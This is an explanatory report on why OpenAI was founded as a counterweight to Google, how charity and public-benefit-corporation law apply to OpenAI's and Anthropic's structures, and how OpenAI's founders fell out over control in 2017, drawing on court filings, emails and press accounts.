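# The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic out of distrust of rival developers, and the judgement of OpenAI's change from charity to company

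## What must one know about charities, companies and AI developers to follow the dispute?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The founders of each did not trust someone else to build the technology. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 so that Google would not be alone in the field, and several of OpenAI's leaders later left to start Anthropic. OpenAI began as a charity, but a company now does its work. Investors and employees hold most of the company's shares, while the charity holds about a quarter and has the right to appoint the board. Critics call this change, which took place between 2019 and 2025, the conversion. OpenAI disputes the word because the charity keeps formal control.

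Much of the dispute depends on a few terms from company and charity law, several of which have narrower meanings than they seem to.

### The developers and the people

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. It grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded and Google bought in 2014. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, co-founded OpenAI and gave it money early on. He later sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion, but lost because the jury found that he had sued too late, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Two other founders, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, took part in the early arguments over who should run OpenAI. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he became Anthropic's chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, who also worked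 at OpenAI, is Anthropic's president.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had put in more than $13 billion since 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. After the conversion, it owned slightly more of the company than the charity did. Two state attorneys general also matter: Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated.

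Some of the rival developers are linked by ownership. Google, which OpenAI's founders set out to counter, now owns part of Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names Google and Amazon among the holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion more when Anthropic went public.

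### AGI, and why the first to build it might be dangerous

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but people haven't agreed on an exact test for it. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites two other approaches. A 1997 definition was based on whether a machine could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations, and a 2023 Google DeepMind paper sets out five levels with no single threshold. The disagreement matters because OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a charity's purpose determines what it may do with all its assets.

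Some of OpenAI's founders feared both what AGI might do by itself and what it would allow its owner to do. The second fear rests on roughly this reasoning: a government or company now needs people to carry out its plans, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press. The owner of an AGI would need far fewer willing people, because it could run as many copies of the AGI as there were computers to run them on. The first AGI could also help to design its successor, so a lead of a few months might widen when it would normally close. On these assumptions, whoever built AGI first could gain an advantage that neither competitors nor the state could take away.

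That argument depends mostly on the lead widening. If competitors can reproduce a breakthrough within months, the first builder gets little more than a profitable head start. How long a lead lasts is a factual question, but in 2015 nobody had much evidence on it.

OpenAI wrote both kinds of worry into the Charter. It undertook to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also feared a late race between developers that would leave no time for safety precautions, and so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Yet the Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the front of AI development, on the ground that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. These commitments pull against each other,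 because a developer that dreads a race and also insists on being among the leaders will usually end up racing. The standard defence is the counterweight argument: if somebody will build a dangerous technology anyway, a more trustworthy developer should be among the first to build it. (The Charter dates from more than two years after the founding. It is good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to promise in public and weaker evidence of what its founders privately thought in 2015.)

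### What a non-profit is

A non-profit, or charity, is an organisation with no owners. It can charge for services, pay salaries and finish the year with more money than it started with. But it cannot pay the surplus out to anyone as profit; the money has to go to the organisation's stated purpose.

The same restriction covers everything else a charity owns, including shares, patents and the right to control another organisation. OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. A charity can still own a business, even a very profitable one, as long as what the charity receives goes to its purpose. The restriction is harder to apply when outsiders also own part of the business, and harder still when the charity exchanges one kind of claim on the business for another.

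Nearly all the wealth of OpenAI's charity is its stake in the company. The charity entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in shares of the company and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. It gave away about $41 million that year. The increase does not measure what the charity gained from the conversion, because the charity already controlled the company before 2025 and had a claim on any profits above a ceiling set for investors, neither of which is included in money on hand.

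Nobody owns a charity, so nobody personally loses money when its directors misuse its assets, and few people have a reason to sue them. The state attorney general therefore supervises charities for the public and, when necessary, sues to keep their assets devoted to their purpose. California's office has "primary responsibility" for protecting such assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Delaware's office represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

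### An ordinary company and a public benefit corporation

An ordinary company has shareholders, and its directors run it for the shareholders' financial benefit. They may treat workers generously or hold back a risky product only so far as this serves that purpose, as Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC in change-of-control transaction* (2026) explains. The rule still leaves directors wide discretion, because they can nearly always argue that caution will make shareholders more money in the long run.

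A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that has shareholders, can pay them dividends and can list its shares on a stock exchange. Unlike an ordinary company's directors, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a specific public benefit written into its founding certificate, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document in which it offered its shares to the public, gives its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI Group, the company through which OpenAI has worked since October 2025, has the same mission as OpenAI's charity.

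The statute requires directors to balance the public's interests with others, not to put the public first, and it gives the public little means of complaint. A director meets this duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For Anthropic, which charged $83 a share in November 2026, the $2 million threshold is roughly 24,000 shares. OpenAI Group had no listing when ABC News reported its value as $852 billion in June 2026, so its shareholders would have needed the full 2%, worth about $17 billion.

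A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private public benefit corporation needed capital, and a committee of its board negotiated a loan from two existing investors. Once the loan turned into shares, their holding would rise from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, chiefly arguing that the committee had not properly tested whether somebody else would offer more. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control of it must seek the best value reasonably available to shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation have a different task, because they must balance all the interests in the statute, and dismissed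 the claims.

So the form protects directors who accept less money to serve the purpose. A complaint about price could not settle whether it can also restrain directors who neglect the purpose to make money. OpenAI Group has one rule beyond the statute, which the attorneys general obtained in 2025: its directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

### Control and economic stake

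A share usually gives its holder a vote for the directors and a portion of the company's profits, but a company can separate these rights. For example, a company could have 1,001 shares, one of which elects the whole board but earns nothing, while the other thousand have no vote and divide all the profits. If the company paid out $1 million, each of the thousand would receive $1,000. The holder of the single voting share could still replace the board, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive.

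Control is the right to choose who runs a company, and an economic stake is the share of its value that one receives. A figure such as "26% of the company" describes a stake. One must read the rights attached to each class of share to know how much control, if any, comes with it.

Anthropic is close to the imaginary company in structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial interest, holds a single Class T share, which elects a majority of the directors and has no economic rights. Its Class N shares, which Anthropic describes as belonging mainly to business partners, earn as much as the public's shares but carry no votes except where the law requires them. OpenAI Group also has Class N shares, but those carry the charity's power to appoint the board.

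The charity, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, therefore holds ownership and control separately. When the exchange of its old claims for ordinary shares (the recapitalization) closed, it held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation could let its 26% shrink to 5% and still appoint every director, provided it kept its Class N shares. It could also keep the 26% and give up the Class N shares, a decision that the California Attorney General's agreement leaves to the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign critical of the conversion, points out that the Foundation alone can appoint directors but that its right to dismiss them is not exclusive.

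Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares to others, even if the shareholder sells nothing. Somebody with 26 of a company's 100 shares owns 26%, but owns only 20% after the company issues another 30. The stake does not necessarily lose value, because the money new shareholders pay also makes the company worth more.

A warrant is a right to receive more shares later if a stated condition is met. The Foundation's warrant gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price is then, the more shares it receives.

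### Timeline

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce it as a non-profit. |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board. |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates a company in which investors' returns have a ceiling; Microsoft invests $1 billion. |
| 2021 | Former leaders of OpenAI found Anthropic. |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days. |
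| August to October 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI in federal court; Jennings opens her review of OpenAI's plans on 9 October. |
| May 2025 | OpenAI announces that its non-profit will keep control of the business. |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes the recapitalization. |
| May 2026 | A jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge dismisses his case. |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public at $83 each. |
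| 1 December 2026 | The *New York Times* reports that the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025. |

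## Why was OpenAI founded as a counterweight to Google?

The emails that OpenAI's founders wrote at the time clearly show that they distrusted Google. It is much harder to tell whether Google deserved that distrust, because most of the evidence against the company comes from Musk.

### Google buys DeepMind

Musk gave his account in the *Complaint* (2024) that opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI. He says he met Hassabis in 2012 at the factory of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Hassabis impressed on him how dangerous advanced AI could be. In 2013 Musk raised this worry with Larry Page, who then ran Google, telling him that AI might make the human species irrelevant or extinct. Page answered that this would just be "the next stage of evolution" and called Musk a "specist", meaning someone who favours humans over intelligent machines.

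Late in 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. In an hour-long call they made a last, unsuccessful attempt to talk Hassabis out of selling to Google, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI.

Google and DeepMind had promised to set up an ethics board when the sale went through. In April 2015 Hassabis asked Musk about a rumour that he was drafting a letter to the President in favour of regulating AI. Five days later Hassabis announced the board's first meeting. Musk accepted a seat and offered to host the meeting at SpaceX, but afterwards thought the board was a façade for delaying regulation.

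The sale itself is not in doubt, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* also dates DeepMind's founding to 2010 and its sale to 2014. But the complaint's only evidence for Page's remarks, the rival bid and the worthlessness of the ethics board is Musk's word. Nosek was on the call to Hassabis, but Musk's lawyers quoted nothing from him. They also carelessly dated the promise of the board to two years before April 2015, although Google had owned DeepMind for only about fifteen months by then. By 2024 Musk also had his own AI company, xAI, which competed with both Google and OpenAI.

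Neither Page nor Hassabis was a party to Musk's lawsuits, so their words above are as Musk reported them. Musk's account still offers a fair defence of Hassabis. In it, Hassabis was the one who raised the danger with Musk. His company also joined Google in promising an ethics board, which had room for one of Google's best-known critics. Someone who took the risk seriously would do these things, but so would someone who wanted to keep a critic quiet, and Musk's lawyers gave no details of the meeting that might show which motive Hassabis had. Page could believe that machines may eventually succeed humanity and still run a careful laboratory. His remark, if Musk remembered it correctly, is a reason to worry about his values but is little evidence about Google's safeguards.

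### Altman's email of 25 May 2015

Altman was then president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups. In February 2015 he publicly called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he sent Musk the short email that led to OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the full exchange, compiled from emails released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Nearly every sentence of Altman's email relies on a premise he did not argue for.

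Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and answered "almost definitely not". That answer supports building AI only if lesser measures, such as slowing it down or regulating it, would be useless. He evidently saw some value in regulation, since he and Musk were then preparing their letter to the government. But in June he proposed delaying the letter until the new laboratory was under way.

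Altman continued that since AI was coming anyway, he would like to see "someone other than Google" get there first. This argument depends on the assumption that being first matters a great deal. It also requires a reason to think the replacement would behave better than Google, and he gave none in the email. Many of the possible replacements were people he would have liked even less. He also did not consider whether a new competitor might make Google hurry.

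Altman then suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that it could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. He assumed that talent was the scarce resource, so a small group of the right people could catch up with a company that had far more money and computers. Sutskever still thought so in February 2016, when he told Musk that ideas came from top people and that big computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017, however, he was writing that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he wanted ten times as many processors within two months.

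The technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". This would mean little unless a charity's stated purpose could restrain its leaders once its technology had become enormously valuable. In an email of 24 June, Altman proposed that five people decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" wherever the answer was not obvious: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. With AGI the answer would seldom be obvious, so in practice five unelected people would have made most decisions about a technology that was meant to belong to the world.

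Finally, Altman planned to give the researchers "startup-like compensation" by paying them a salary and giving them shares in YC's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. He assumed that a charity could match the rewards of a start-up without handing out stakes in its own technology.

Musk replied to the May email that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", and to the June one, "Agree on all". In November he objected that the YC shares muddied people's incentives, and said "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (an ordinary company alongside a charity) would probably be better. The founders chose a charity anyway. Musk later sued over its conversion to a company, and OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about his November comments at the 2026 trial, PBS reported.

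Filled out with its missing premises, the counterweight argument runs like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great power over what happens next.
3. The developer now in front is less trustworthy than we are.
4. We can overtake that developer, or stay close enough to limit its power.
5. Our taking part will not do more harm than good, for instance by making everybody hurry.
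6. Therefore we should build AGI.

The founders wavered over what they wanted in step 4. In a June email, Altman gave the mission as "to create the first general AI", which is a plan to win. Other statements describe a balance of power. In March 2016 Brockman, preparing answers for *Wired* magazine, wrote that many agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk wrote the following month that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers likewise wrote that OpenAI was to be "a meaningful counterweight to Google's DeepMind".

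The founders wanted both to reach AGI before Google and to balance Google's power, but these aims need opposite assumptions about how long a lead in AGI lasts. If the lead is permanent, either Google or OpenAI will end up with no rival to balance it. If competitors can catch up, a balance is possible, but then Google arriving first is much less frightening and beating it is less urgent.

### The contest for researchers

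If talent was scarce, OpenAI's contest with Google would begin with hiring. OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015, during the week of NIPS, then the biggest technical conference on AI. That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to kill the project. He added that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" OpenAI's recruits at the conference, and proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

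OpenAI had been offering its founding researchers $175,000. The day after the launch it raised this to $275,000 and asked each of them for a personal promise to ignore all counter-offers. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what OpenAI was paying and what he had heard of pay elsewhere:

| Employer | Person | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Founding researchers | $275,000 salary plus YC shares |
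| OpenAI | Later recruits | $175,000 salary plus $125,000 annual bonus |
| DeepMind | John Schulman (offer) | $250,000 in total |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow (current pay) | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch (current pay) | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Facebook | Wojciech Zaremba (spoken offer) | About $1.25 million |
| Apple | Various (offers) | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus shares |

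The only DeepMind figure on the list is lower than what OpenAI paid its own founding team, although Brockman added that Schulman thought he could easily have got $300,000. Google seems to have offered Sutskever a great deal to stay, since Brockman worried about Google "throwing around" such numbers again, but he did not write down the amount. The claim of massive counter-offers therefore rests on what Altman had heard. The largest recorded sum came from Facebook, so OpenAI was competing for staff with the wider industry as well as Google.

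OpenAI could not outbid its rivals for researchers, but its charitable purpose made up part of the difference. Altman reported that his recruits felt great and were saying DeepMind's offers lacked "do the right thing". Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group, and that this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk was blunter about the launch announcement, saying, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." This doesn't make the founders insincere, but their promise to work for everybody's benefit was useful to them from the first day, and some researchers turned down a lot of money partly because of it.

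Musk's alarm about DeepMind grew after the launch. On 19 February 2016 he put the chance that it would create a "deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%, though perhaps not above 50%. Three days later, when Brockman asked how far to go in matching other employers, Musk told him to pay whatever was necessary. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He cited no statement by Hassabis or anyone else at DeepMind as evidence that they held such a philosophy.

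The famous warning that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" comes from a September 2017 message that Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman, as the court copy reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows. Tom's Hardware wrongly attributes it to Musk in 2016. Sutskever was describing Musk's fear, which he said he and Brockman shared, and he went on to warn that Musk might become such a dictator himself.

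### What the founders put in writing

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quoted the announcement as calling for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely". Because the original made an exception for safety, the edited text makes the founders' commitment to openness look more absolute than it was.

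The certificate of incorporation, the legal document that founded the charity, dates from 8 December 2015. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), with which the charity registered in California. Under the certificate, the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and no part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the charity closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

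The certificate is much looser on openness. The corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing it for anyone to use and modify. This wording promises only an effort and lets the directors judge when to make it. In April 2020 the charity replaced this commitment with one to seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged when it asked the court to reject Musk's claims before trial. The 2015 certificate does not mention Google or AGI, and it does not forbid the charity to own a company.

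OpenAI went further when it applied for tax exemption in September 2016. It told the tax authority that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it had no plans for joint ventures with profit-making companies and intended to make its research freely available to the public. These plans were not permanent promises, but the tax authority would reasonably take them seriously when deciding whether to grant the exemption.

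In private the founders had already agreed that the openness would be temporary. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the released emails wrote to Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Sutskever wrote that if AI at some point improved too fast for anyone to react, and if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to AGI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" so long as everyone benefited from the results. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup."

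That reply weakens Musk's later complaint that OpenAI betrayed him by keeping its models secret, which is why OpenAI (2024) published the exchange. But Sutskever had argued for secrecy on safety grounds, so Musk was agreeing to secrecy that protects the public, not secrecy that protects sales. OpenAI made the same distinction on an early page about its mission, where it said it would in time develop ways of keeping dangerous technology private, but "We will not keep information private for private benefit".

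### The billion dollars

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015, Musk wrote to Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He said they should announce a $1 billion commitment and that he would cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

The announcement listed the donors, including Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud-computing business, and put their total commitment at $1 billion. OpenAI wrote that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Some press reports omitted this qualification. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that several technology giants had joined to invest $1 billion.

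OpenAI received about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020, according to tax filings it cited in court. That is roughly 13% of the announced sum. The counterweight to Google also turned to another technology giant, Microsoft, for discounted computing. In September 2016, nine months after OpenAI's launch, Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft then offered a $50 million arrangement that required no promotion.

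Musk has given a smaller figure for his contribution each time. In March 2023 he wrote that he had given $100 million, a figure that Mollman (2023) repeated in the headline of *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming '$30B market cap for-profit'*. Two months later he told CNBC that it was more like $50 million, according to The Tribune. In his complaint of February 2024, he put it at more than $44 million. At the trial in April 2026 he testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported.

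One might guess that the $44 million includes the rent Musk paid for OpenAI's offices and that the $38 million leaves it out. But the lower figure already contains $12.7 million of rent, according to the judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026. The rest of it is about $25 million, which matches five quarterly gifts of $5 million. A comparison by period shows where the two totals part:

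| Period | Musk's *Complaint* | The judge's *Order* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2017 | About $35 million | About $28 million |
| 2018 to September 2020 | About $9 million | Just under $10 million |
| Total | More than $44 million | About $38 million |

The $9 million and the $28 million come from subtracting the other figures from the totals. The whole difference lies in the first two years, when Musk was making his quarterly gifts. If the complaint counted one $5 million payment too many, that would explain most of the difference, but this is a guess. Musk gave through intermediaries, but the money seems to have reached OpenAI. The judge noted that no party had identified a case in which an intermediary failed to pass it on.

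The $38 million figure is much better supported. The judge treated it as undisputed, Musk swore to it, and his money manager's testimony agreed with it, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. The larger figure still appears in commentary such as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, written after the verdict.

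On the lower figure, Musk supplied about 29% of what the charity raised by 2020. Business Recorder reported that his lawyers claimed he supplied 60% of its "early seed funding". That share is correct only if the seed funding totalled about $63 million, which would exclude much of what other donors gave later.

Whether Musk broke his promise of $1 billion depends on how one reads it. He promised to cover any shortfall, which came to more than $860 million. But the announcement set no date for the money, and Musk testified that he began to lose trust in the other founders around 2017. According to OpenAI, they had concluded by that year that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, so even the full pledge would not have lasted long.

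## Why did OpenAI's founders fall out over who would control it?

By the summer of 2017 all four founders thought OpenAI would need a company that could take investors' money. Musk wanted at least initial control of that company. Brockman and Sutskever nearly agreed, then decided that his terms could give one man the power they had founded OpenAI to keep from Google.

### What the computers would cost

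Sutskever set out the figures in an email of 12 July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published in full. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, a second AI laboratory inside Google, had around 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He expected the new processors to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year.

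A charity could have raised that much, since Musk alone was then giving $20 million a year. Later years would be harder to fund, because Sutskever thought spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He had "reason to believe" that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total, but $10 billion is about 75 times what the charity raised from donors between 2016 and 2020. He also thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI.

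So the case for a company rested on a forecast, and OpenAI needed money less urgently in 2017 than the later talk of billions suggests. In November 2017, Brockman noted that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars from donors, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions.

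### Who would own and run the company

Shivon Zilis, who later joined OpenAI's board, relayed many of the messages about the company between Musk and the others. She was hardly neutral. She has worked for two of Musk's companies and has four children with him, according to Techzine's *Musk wanted Tesla to acquire OpenAI*. On 13 July Brockman texted her that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the non-profit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event."

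The founders then spent about six weeks considering different structures, a period Zilis testified about in 2026 (Local News Matters, 2026). She counted more than 20 variations (*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*).

Musk wanted most of the shares. A text exchange between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September describes him as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50% to 60%. He also wanted to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he proposed appointing four directors, with Brockman, Sutskever and Altman holding three seats between them, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members and probably to 16, when his four votes would be 25%, his "min comfort level". According to Bloomberg, Musk told jurors at the trial that he had intended his majority stake to shrink quickly too.

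Another rule in the same email makes that doubtful. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could keep a newcomer out. Musk could therefore have kept his majority for as long as he liked, provided his four appointees voted with him. The other three could also have blocked newcomers, but that would only have preserved his majority. Musk wrote that a board vote is almost never pivotal among sensible people, which is a good reason not to worry much about control, but he still insisted on having it.

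Brockman was inclined to divide the shares equally, and the others were willing to consider giving more to whoever put in cash. They were more flexible on control than they later sounded. Zilis told Musk on 28 August that they would accept his having more control if he gave the company more of his time. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk replied within minutes: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

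Brockman, Altman and OpenAI, all of whom Musk was suing, have given accounts of the dispute. Brockman testified that one meeting became so heated that he feared Musk would attack him, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Co-Founder Testifies He Feared Elon Musk 'Would Attack' Him Physically*. Altman testified that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI says Musk also spoke of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars.

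Zilis's note listed seven open questions about control, Musk's hours, the division of shares and the size of the first fundraising. None was about what the charity should receive for its staff and research. In his email about the board, Musk reserved no seat for the charity either.

### The email of 20 September 2017

The founders came close to a deal. Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September. Five days later Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said the two of them had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realised they had made a mistake.

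He and Brockman shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. He told Musk it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator" (as reproduced by Internal Tech Emails), especially when they could devise one that prevented this.

Musk had already assured Brockman and Sutskever that he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever answered that Musk said he hated being chief executive, yet insisted on the post so that everyone would know he was in charge. Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was really on track to AGI.

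The answer about leaving is the better argument because it applies to any chief executive. Researchers can restrain an employer by threatening to resign only while the employer needs them, and AGI might end that need. Musk's insistence on a title is weak evidence of what he would have done years later. But Sutskever only had to show that nothing in the proposed structure would stop Musk from becoming a dictator, not that he would become one.

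In 2015 the founders responded to a developer they distrusted by starting a rival run by people they trusted more. Now two of them were arguing that no founder could be trusted to hold the power alone. This weakens the counterweight argument, which assumes that "we" are more trustworthy than the leading developer, because the founders could not agree on which of them to trust.

Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgements because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for what a system tries to minimise, used here to mean what he really wanted. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, why his stated reasons had changed, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They did not claim to know the answers, and in the same email they praised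 Altman for standing up to Musk when they had been ready to let the matter go. They also admitted that the prospect of money had made them careless about control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit. He would no longer fund it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it. But Altman told her that he had lost a lot of trust in the two of them, found their messages childish at times and needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Within three days of the email, each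 of the four had expressed distrust of at least one of the others.

### Tesla, the withheld money and Musk's exit

Musk soon explained what a commitment would involve. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted two more seats on the charity's board and their promise not to quit for some time or recruit colleagues away. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to these terms.

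Meanwhile, OpenAI wrote in 2024, Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million in the middle of the negotiations, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. The timing makes Musk's decision look like pressure. Musk testified that he had begun to suspect he was "being swindled", according to the judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. He may have had both motives. He kept paying the office rent until 2020, which he probably would not have done if he had meant to leave the charity without money.

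Musk also proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, where by OpenAI's account it would have had a billion-dollar budget immediately and exponentially more later. Zilis testified that a seat on Tesla's board for Altman "was on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Sutskever and Brockman had already objected in September to Tesla's buying Cerebras, a chip start-up, on OpenAI's behalf, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. That objection applies much more strongly to giving Tesla all of OpenAI.

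In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says this would have involved a for-profit subsidiary and that Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January. By 31 January he opposed the offering, warning of "a massive loss of credibility", and OpenAI says it had also become less keen on the idea. That day he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that their biggest tool was the moral high ground, and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit".

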